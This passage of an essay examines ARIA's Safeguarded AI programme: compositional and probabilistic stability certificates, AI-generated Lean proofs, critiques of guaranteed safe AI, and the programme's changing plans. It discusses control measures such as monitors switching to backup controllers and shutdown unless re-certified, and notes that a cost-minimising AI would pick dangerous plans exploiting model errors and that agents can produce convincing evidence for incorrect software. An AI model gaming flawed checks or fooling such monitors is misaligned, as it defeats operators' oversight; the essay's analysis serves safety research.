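They also have to choose the local bounds well. With links of strength 2, the joined system is stable, but the bounds above give only $V' \le V_1 - V_2$, which doesn't show whether it is. A different pair of bounds, $V_1' \le -2V_1 + u_1^2/2$ and $V_2' \le -3V_2 + u_2^2/3$, gives $V' \le -\tfrac{2}{3}V_1 - V_2$ and proves stability. Both pairs correctly describe the same stations. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, warn that designing such contracts between parts is much harder than using existing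 ones, especially when the parts influence each other in a loop. Such loops are common on a grid, where nearly every part influences every other.

Computer scientists call this method assume-guarantee reasoning, and it goes back to work by Amir Pnueli in the 1980s. Each part has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Capucci and Myers put the method into the mathematics of joined systems and prove a general rule for it. Suppose each part stays in its safe states and keeps its guarantee whenever its assumption holds. Then the whole system does the same under two conditions:

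1. The parts' guarantees together imply the guarantee for the whole.
2. The parts' guarantees, plus the assumption about the outside world, imply every part's assumption.

The reasoning moves forward in time, so it isn't circular even though each power station relies on the other's guarantee. If both stations are in safe states now, their present outputs satisfy their guarantees, so both receive acceptable inputs and are in safe states at the next step. The same argument applies to every later step, so the stations remain in safe states provided they start in them.

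Capucci and Myers also prove that a certificate for a simplified system carries over to a more detailed system that maps to it. For example, a proof that the simple epidemic model never has more infectious people than the hospitals can treat would also cover the version with young and old patients, as long as both groups recover at the same rate. This could save a lot of work on a grid, if the simplification is exact.

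For differential equations, Capucci and Myers's result covers systems that stay near their operating point when they start near it, and stray only as far as outside disturbances push them. The result requires that the assumption about the outside world depend only on the inputs from outside, and that the links between the parts not use up all the parts' tendency to settle. Capucci and Myers call the amount the links use "slack". In the example with two stations, the weak links use 1 unit of a settling rate of at least 3, while the strong links would need 9, but neither station has more than 5. Slack adds up as systems are joined, so a grid built in many layers could fail the second condition even if each join adds only a little.

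This is an advance for premise 5 because it extends the compositional approach from models to proofs, but it is still some way from a tool for engineers. The general rule covers claims that a system stays within a set of safe states. Capucci and Myers leave broader claims about behaviour over time, along with practical software, to future work. Differential equations did not fit their general construction and needed a separate one. The rule also checks contracts that people or machines have already written, so the difficulty that Ghasemi and colleagues describe remains.

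Some parts have no obvious contract. For example, nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian that could be used in a contract guaranteeing that a self-driving car's camera system detects them. Dalrymple and colleagues call this compositional verification without compositional specifications. They point to research that derives contracts for the parts from a requirement on the whole car, such as not hitting anything.

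### Neural networks and chance

An AI's controller would probably contain a neural network. Ammann thinks a closed-form proof that such a controller keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. She proposes a neural certificate instead, in which a second network serves as $V$. The second network is also opaque, but this doesn't affect the check, because the checker treats the network as a long formula and tests whether its value falls in every state, regardless of how the formula was produced.

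There is good evidence that this works for computer chips. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) trained networks on random runs of circuit designs. Each network assigns every state of a circuit a number that never rises as the circuit runs, and that drops whenever the circuit takes a step that a violation of the specification would have to repeat forever. The number cannot drop forever, so if a solver confirms this pattern for all states, the violation is impossible. On 194 standard problems, with any time limit under five hours, the method completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial tool and 60% more than one of the best academic tools. But unlike a grid, a circuit comes with an almost perfect world model, because it has a finite number of states and its designers have already written down exactly how it behaves.

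A team can also avoid proving much about the main controller. Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and the certificate covers the whole system. The main controller can be arbitrarily complex, provided that the monitor switches to the backup while there is still time to recover.

Chance calls for a different kind of certificate. Imagine a battery store too large ever to fill. Each hour its charge rises by one unit with probability 2/3 or falls by one unit with probability 1/3, and there is a blackout if it runs empty. Let $V = (1/2)^n$ when the store holds $n$ units. The average value of $V$ an hour later is

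$$\tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n+1} + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n,$$

the same as now. $V$ equals 1 when the store is empty. Since its average never rises, the chance of ever reaching 1 is no more than its starting value. With 10 units in store, the chance of a blackout at any time in the future is at most 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. Mathematicians call a quantity whose average never rises a supermartingale, and checking one equation about it replaces simulating endless random futures.

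This certificate depends heavily on the model's numbers. If the true chance of a fall is 0.4 instead of 1/3, the risk of a blackout is about 1.7%, nearly eighteen times as high. The proof is still valid for the model, but the model doesn't match the real battery. To guard against this, the experts could give a range instead of a single number. If they say the chance is between 0.3 and 0.4, then $V = (2/3)^n$ works for every value in the range, even if the chance changes from hour to hour. The resulting limit of 1.7% is a weaker guarantee, but it is much more likely to be true.

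Two papers from spring 2025 extend such certificates to a wide class of specifications about behaviour over unlimited time, such as a requirement that power always returns after a failure. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) uses a certificate with two parts. One bounds the chance that the system leaves a certain set of states, and the other proves that the specification holds if the system stays there. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for random systems whose equations use only polynomials, and this method can also design the controller.

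Scale is still the main obstacle. Abate sees an acute need for better software and for methods that can handle larger systems and more kinds of random behaviour. One recent approach uses the training samples instead of a solver to give a statistical guarantee for the certificate. It works better on large systems, but it has some of the weakness of testing, because the guarantee depends on the samples resembling the situations the system will meet.

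### When AI writes the proofs

Finding proofs became much easier in 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory. He made it with the company's AI model, Claude, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, but Torres also reports that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

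A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists four criteria: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Guaranteed safe AI calls for this arrangement, in which an AI searches for a proof and simple programs check it, so nobody has to trust the AI.

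The first criterion would be the hardest to meet for a power grid. Number theorists had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The community copied it into its own file and used two tools to compare it with what Alpöge had proved. A theorem about a grid has the form "in this model, this controller meets this specification", so its statement contains the whole world model. Reviewers would have to vet a description of power lines, weather and demand, and that description would change whenever somebody built a wind farm.

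A checked proof also establishes only its formal statement. In early December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that OpenAI gave two proofs, only one of which has a Lean version. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, while the papers also argue that there are infinitely many. Similarly, a checked proof that a controller prevents blackouts would not show whether it wears out the transformers.

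Some mathematicians object to this arrangement. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complains that nobody can take responsibility for such a proof or even understand it. This matters less for a grid in one way, because the operators want the lights to stay on and don't need to understand why $V$ falls. But every model of a grid is slightly wrong. When engineers discover an error in the model, someone who understands the proof may see at once whether it still holds. If nobody has read its 17 million lines, the engineers can only ask the AI for a new one.

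If proofs are easy to produce, most of the remaining risk lies in what people ask the AI to prove. Ammann writes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Lahiri (2026) makes the same argument about software in *Intent Formalization*, and calls the difference between what users want and what a program precisely does the "intent gap". AI can help narrow this gap. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI produce cases on which two candidate specifications disagree, so that people can say which one they meant. For example, a rule against any outage longer than an hour and a rule against more than an hour of outages per year sound alike, but ten half-hour outages in one year satisfy the first and break the second.

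However, better proof search cannot supply missing knowledge about the system. If the experts in the battery example could only narrow the chance of a fall to between 0.3 and 0.5, no certificate could put the risk of ever running empty below 100%, because at 0.5 the battery is certain to run empty eventually. They would need to measure the battery more precisely or replace it with a better one.

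## Whether the models can be trusted, audited and built in time

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can model a system like a power grid well enough for a proof about the model to protect the public. Engineers can measure a battery very precisely, but a grid also depends on weather, markets and possible saboteurs.

### When the model is wrong

Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, answers these critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She counts Andrew Dickson's critique as one of the two most substantive. Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers could guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they could not guarantee the landing itself, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. Dickson expects proofs about AI to have similar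 limits. He expects any proof to concern a "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain" picture of the world, to hold for short periods at best, and to need detailed data about the state the world starts in.

Ammann agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but she replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. Suppose a grid model gives a range of 38 to 44 gigawatts for tomorrow evening's demand and 5 to 12 gigawatts for wind supply. In the worst case, other power stations must supply 44 − 5 = 39 gigawatts. A plan that has 40 gigawatts ready is safe for every combination within those ranges, and nobody needs to know what each household is doing at the start of the evening. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, because the outcomes it allows always include the real one.

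The hard part is choosing the ranges. If wind output drops to 3 gigawatts, the plan can fail even though its proof is valid. The modellers could allow for no wind at all, but then other stations would have to keep 44 gigawatts ready, 5 more than before, and somebody would have to pay for the extra capacity. The modellers can't prove how wide to make the ranges, so they have to rely on weather records and judgement.

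Ammann also points out that a model can leave out a lot of detail and still be useful. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat, and the engineers replaced it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. The example is less reassuring than it looks because, as Ammann says, the springs came with no certified limit on their error, so they are not an overapproximation in her sense. The stakes were also low, since a robot that misjudges the rubber only loses a point.

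Errors in the model become more dangerous when an AI searches for plans. Suppose the model wrongly approves one plan in a thousand because it leaves out how hot the transformers get. A plan picked at random will probably be fine. But an AI that tries 10,000 plans will find about ten bad ones, and if running the transformers hot saves money, those ten may be the cheapest plans that pass. An AI told to minimise cost would then choose a dangerous plan almost every time, without intending to deceive. An attacker could look for such plans on purpose.

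Ammann's second line of defence is a monitor that switches to a backup controller when the readings depart from what the model allows. In one version, the AI may take an action only if the backup could still recover the system afterwards, so the verifier only has to check a few steps ahead. A team can also approve the AI for a fixed period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes another check. These safeguards suit the hourly balancing of a grid, provided instruments measure whatever is going wrong and the trouble doesn't spread faster than the backup can act. They help much less with Fong's other use of AI, advising on where to build power stations, because a station lasts for decades and a backup controller can't reverse the choice of site.

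Dickson would accept formal models as a source of rough estimates, but he objects to what he takes to be a promise of zero failures. Ammann calls this a false dichotomy, because a proof can also establish that the chance of some failure is at most 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this kind of limit, so Dickson's objection does not apply to them here. But Ammann also includes a weaker kind of proof, which shows that a computation would arrive at a correct limit if it ran for long enough. If the computation stops early, it may not have found every way the system can fail, so a figure of 1% from it is only an estimate. Fong's "almost guarantees" could describe either a proven limit or an estimate of this kind.

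The other critique Ammann singles out is *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. He argues that some proposals would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of our RNA does. This objection applies less to Fong's argument because people designed the grid and have drawings of it, but a grid model offers no protection against an engineered virus. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on making AI itself safe. Ammann doesn't claim that it can, and wants to combine the two.

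Dickson is right about what a proof can establish, and Ammann doesn't dispute it. Ammann's best argument is that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and a formal model at least puts them in writing, where others can challenge them. That is a good reason to build the models but a weaker reason to trust them, because the written assumptions would also omit the hot transformers.

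### Who can judge the model

Written assumptions help only if somebody can judge them. Fong asks for a transparent model, which could mean one that is inspectable (anyone with access can look at every part), understandable (a reader can tell what would happen if a part changed) or correct (it matches the real system).

Being open to inspection, easy to understand and correct are separate properties. Anyone can open the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the checkers accept it, but nobody can keep all 17 million lines in mind. The epidemic model in which the epidemiologist and the doctor meant different things by $I$ was easy to read but wrong. An experienced operator's rule of thumb may be correct even though nobody has written it down.

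A compositional model is easier to inspect because reviewers can take it one part at a time, but a power grid has many parts. Suppose there are 2,000, each with a 99.9% chance of being free of errors after review. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole model is free of errors is $0.999^{2000}$, or about 14%. If the parts are instead copies of 50 standard descriptions of components such as lines and transformers, the chance that all the descriptions are correct is about 95%. Reviewers still have to check each copy's settings and how the copies connect. Even so, reuse is one of the better arguments for building models compositionally, and it doesn't depend on advanced mathematics.

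Fong wants people to negotiate over these models, but ARIA is designing much of the underlying software for machines to use. Ammann's thesis proposes storing models and proofs as structured objects that AI agents, the expected heaviest users, can search and change directly. People would work through a separate layer that translates between informal intentions and formal models and highlights edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If this works, a small team could audit the output of a much larger fleet of agents. The thesis presents this auditability as a research goal, which the programme still has to achieve.

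Recent work on software shows why the auditors would need this help. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents building verified proof checkers with no human review of the code. It warns that agents can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software. The project therefore protected the specifications, documented every remaining assumption and trusted no agent or solver by default. The paper concludes that people should now focus on the specifications. This approach leaves people little to read, which is harder to achieve when the specification refers to a model of a national grid.

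The people affected by a blackout would find even the short version difficult. Residents can't be expected to review power-flow equations, but they can have a view on whether a hospital should lose power before a factory does. Fong's wording allows for this, since he wants the constraints, which are much shorter than the model, stated in accessible terms. Residents would then have to rely on experts to confirm that the model correctly predicts which buildings lose power, and their confidence would depend on who those experts are and whether anyone can challenge them. Ammann's thesis contains a call for social scientists to work on this, including on how to combine the preferences of people who disagree about acceptable risk.

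Researchers could test whether CatColab diagrams are easier to judge than ordinary code by planting errors in a grid model, giving one group of engineers the diagrams and another the equivalent code, and counting the errors each group finds. A third group could build part of the model themselves, which would test Patterson's claim that builders notice mistakes that reviewers miss. We would learn more from such a trial than from any new theorem about premise 2, that safe use requires a model people can inspect and negotiate over. CatColab's fast development shows that its programmers can extend it quickly, but is little evidence of how well an outsider can read the results.

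### Harmful uses

John Baez, whose mathematics Topos uses, has chosen to stay out of Safeguarded AI. In August 2025, he wrote that he was watching it "with fascination and profoundly mixed emotions". A reader, Colin Rust, replied that any safety technique might also make AI more capable, but that people are still more likely to promote safety if they aim at it than if they aim at capability.

Baez accepted this comparison and was glad that ARIA was paying category theorists to work on safety instead of on more powerful AI. But he thought the comparison left out their other options, such as measuring biodiversity or modelling epidemics, as he does. He also conceded that mathematics developed for these purposes can still end up being used in AI. His work on joining systems, which his group uses for epidemiology, helped inspire the double operadic theory of systems.

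That left him with three options: do powerful applied mathematics and try to steer it towards good uses, avoid it if the possible harm is large, or develop it and let history decide. He rejected the last as "wilfully avoiding responsibility for the consequences of my actions" and said he was wavering between the other two. Working only on something harmless, such as the mathematics of music, would also feel to him like shirking.

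Matteo Capucci, who works on the programme, answered that it amounts to "next-gen control theory". Human experts do most of the balancing of electric grids today, and he thinks much of the ecological transition depends on doing it better. He admits that category theorists work too abstractly for anyone to rule out harmful applications. In his view, withdrawing would waste the privilege and resources society has given them, so they should encourage good applications and be politically active.

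Neither position makes the tools safer. A verifier checks a controller against whatever specification it is given, so it would certify one designed to cut power to a rebellious district as readily as one designed to keep the power on. Baez's abstention did not stop others from using his work. Capucci relies on politics but gives no reason to expect it to go well.

ARIA's plans also make the concern about AI capabilities more concrete than it was in this exchange. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that AI companies are eager for new tasks to train their models on, and that the programme will release its toolkit as open source so that they can use it to improve formal reasoning. He calls this a "win-win", because models that are better at proofs will make the tools more valuable. It also has a real safety benefit, since a model in training has to prove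 its code correct for all cases, which makes a proof checker harder to fool than a set of tests. But a project meant to contain powerful AI would also be helping to train it, which is very close to what Rust described.

### Whether the tools will be ready

In its original thesis for the programme, published in early 2024, ARIA planned to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The political aim was for this to help build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. One strand of the programme was to develop specialised AI systems that could use the new modelling tools.

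ARIA cancelled that strand in November 2025. Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so the skills he had planned to pay for would probably arrive anyway. He thought it more likely than not that he would fund no team. When he mentioned this shortly before applications closed, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the strand immediately. Ammann puts the money redirected to tooling at £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget.

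The theory work also narrowed. Many teams had been designing mathematical languages for the programme, and David Jaz Myers of Topos was supposed to integrate them all, which Baez considered a huge job. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, Baez reported that all but a few teams had been cut off from the main project and could "now do whatever they want". The main project kept the double operadic theory, some example applications, and a "categorical core" of software for programming with category theory. By September 2026, Myers, Sophie Libkind, Capucci and others were to write a 300-page account of how it all works.

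Many of the released teams seem to have kept their funding. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least 11 theory projects as active and at least seven as closed. Myers's project at Topos Research UK was still active, so Topos still had a central part in the mathematics. Ammann's reading list for the programme also includes CatColab and Fong's textbook.

Ammann's May 2026 thesis still bets on category theory. Her most ambitious hope is to repeat what happened with databases after 1970, when Edgar Codd's relational model gave them a mathematical foundation and the query language SQL was built on it. The political aim has changed more. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will now work on making society more resilient. This weakens the link between Fong's premises and AI safety in general. A grid operator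 can still insist on a checked plan, but the programme no longer expects governments to require one from every powerful AI in time.

The first applications will be in cybersecurity. Ammann cites an American defence research programme, HACMS, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much expert labour. ARIA now funds projects of this kind, and argued in its call for them that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". One of them, Keystone, will verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once, where a flaw could leak one customer's queries to another (*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, 2026).

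AI has sped up this kind of work. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the libraries' compiled code. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist used a fleet of AI agents to do the kind of verification that once took expert teams years. It reports that checking proofs by machine had become essential to productivity at that pace, but does not claim that other researchers would get the same results.

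The objection that AI will advance faster than the tools is therefore much weaker for software than it was when the programme began. The same progress that led ARIA to cancel one strand has made proofs easier to produce. Software also suits AI because compiled code is already an exact description of what the computer is supposed to do. For a grid, people have to gather measurements, settle what engineers and meteorologists mean by their terms, and agree on acceptable risks. Ammann's reply to the critics depends on AI drafting the model much faster than people could, but faster drafting also leaves people with more to audit.

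Even for software, proofs cover only part of the problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks formal verification ninth in importance, argues that securing only the parts people can define formally would still leave AI agents far fewer ways to exploit a system. The LessWrong post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* is more guarded. Its author compares security to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, and thinks the stack will still have holes even if one verified slice has none.

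Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. This would be useful because it could stop an attacker from sending a false command to a substation. But it would let through a genuine command from an AI that the operator had authorised, and only a world model could predict whether that command would black out a city.

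Energy systems are on Ammann's list of applications to attempt as the tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027, and in May she had not decided whether to open another call for applications that year. She expects the most important uses to come after the programme ends, from people outside it, so someone else will probably have to pay for a model like the one Fong describes.
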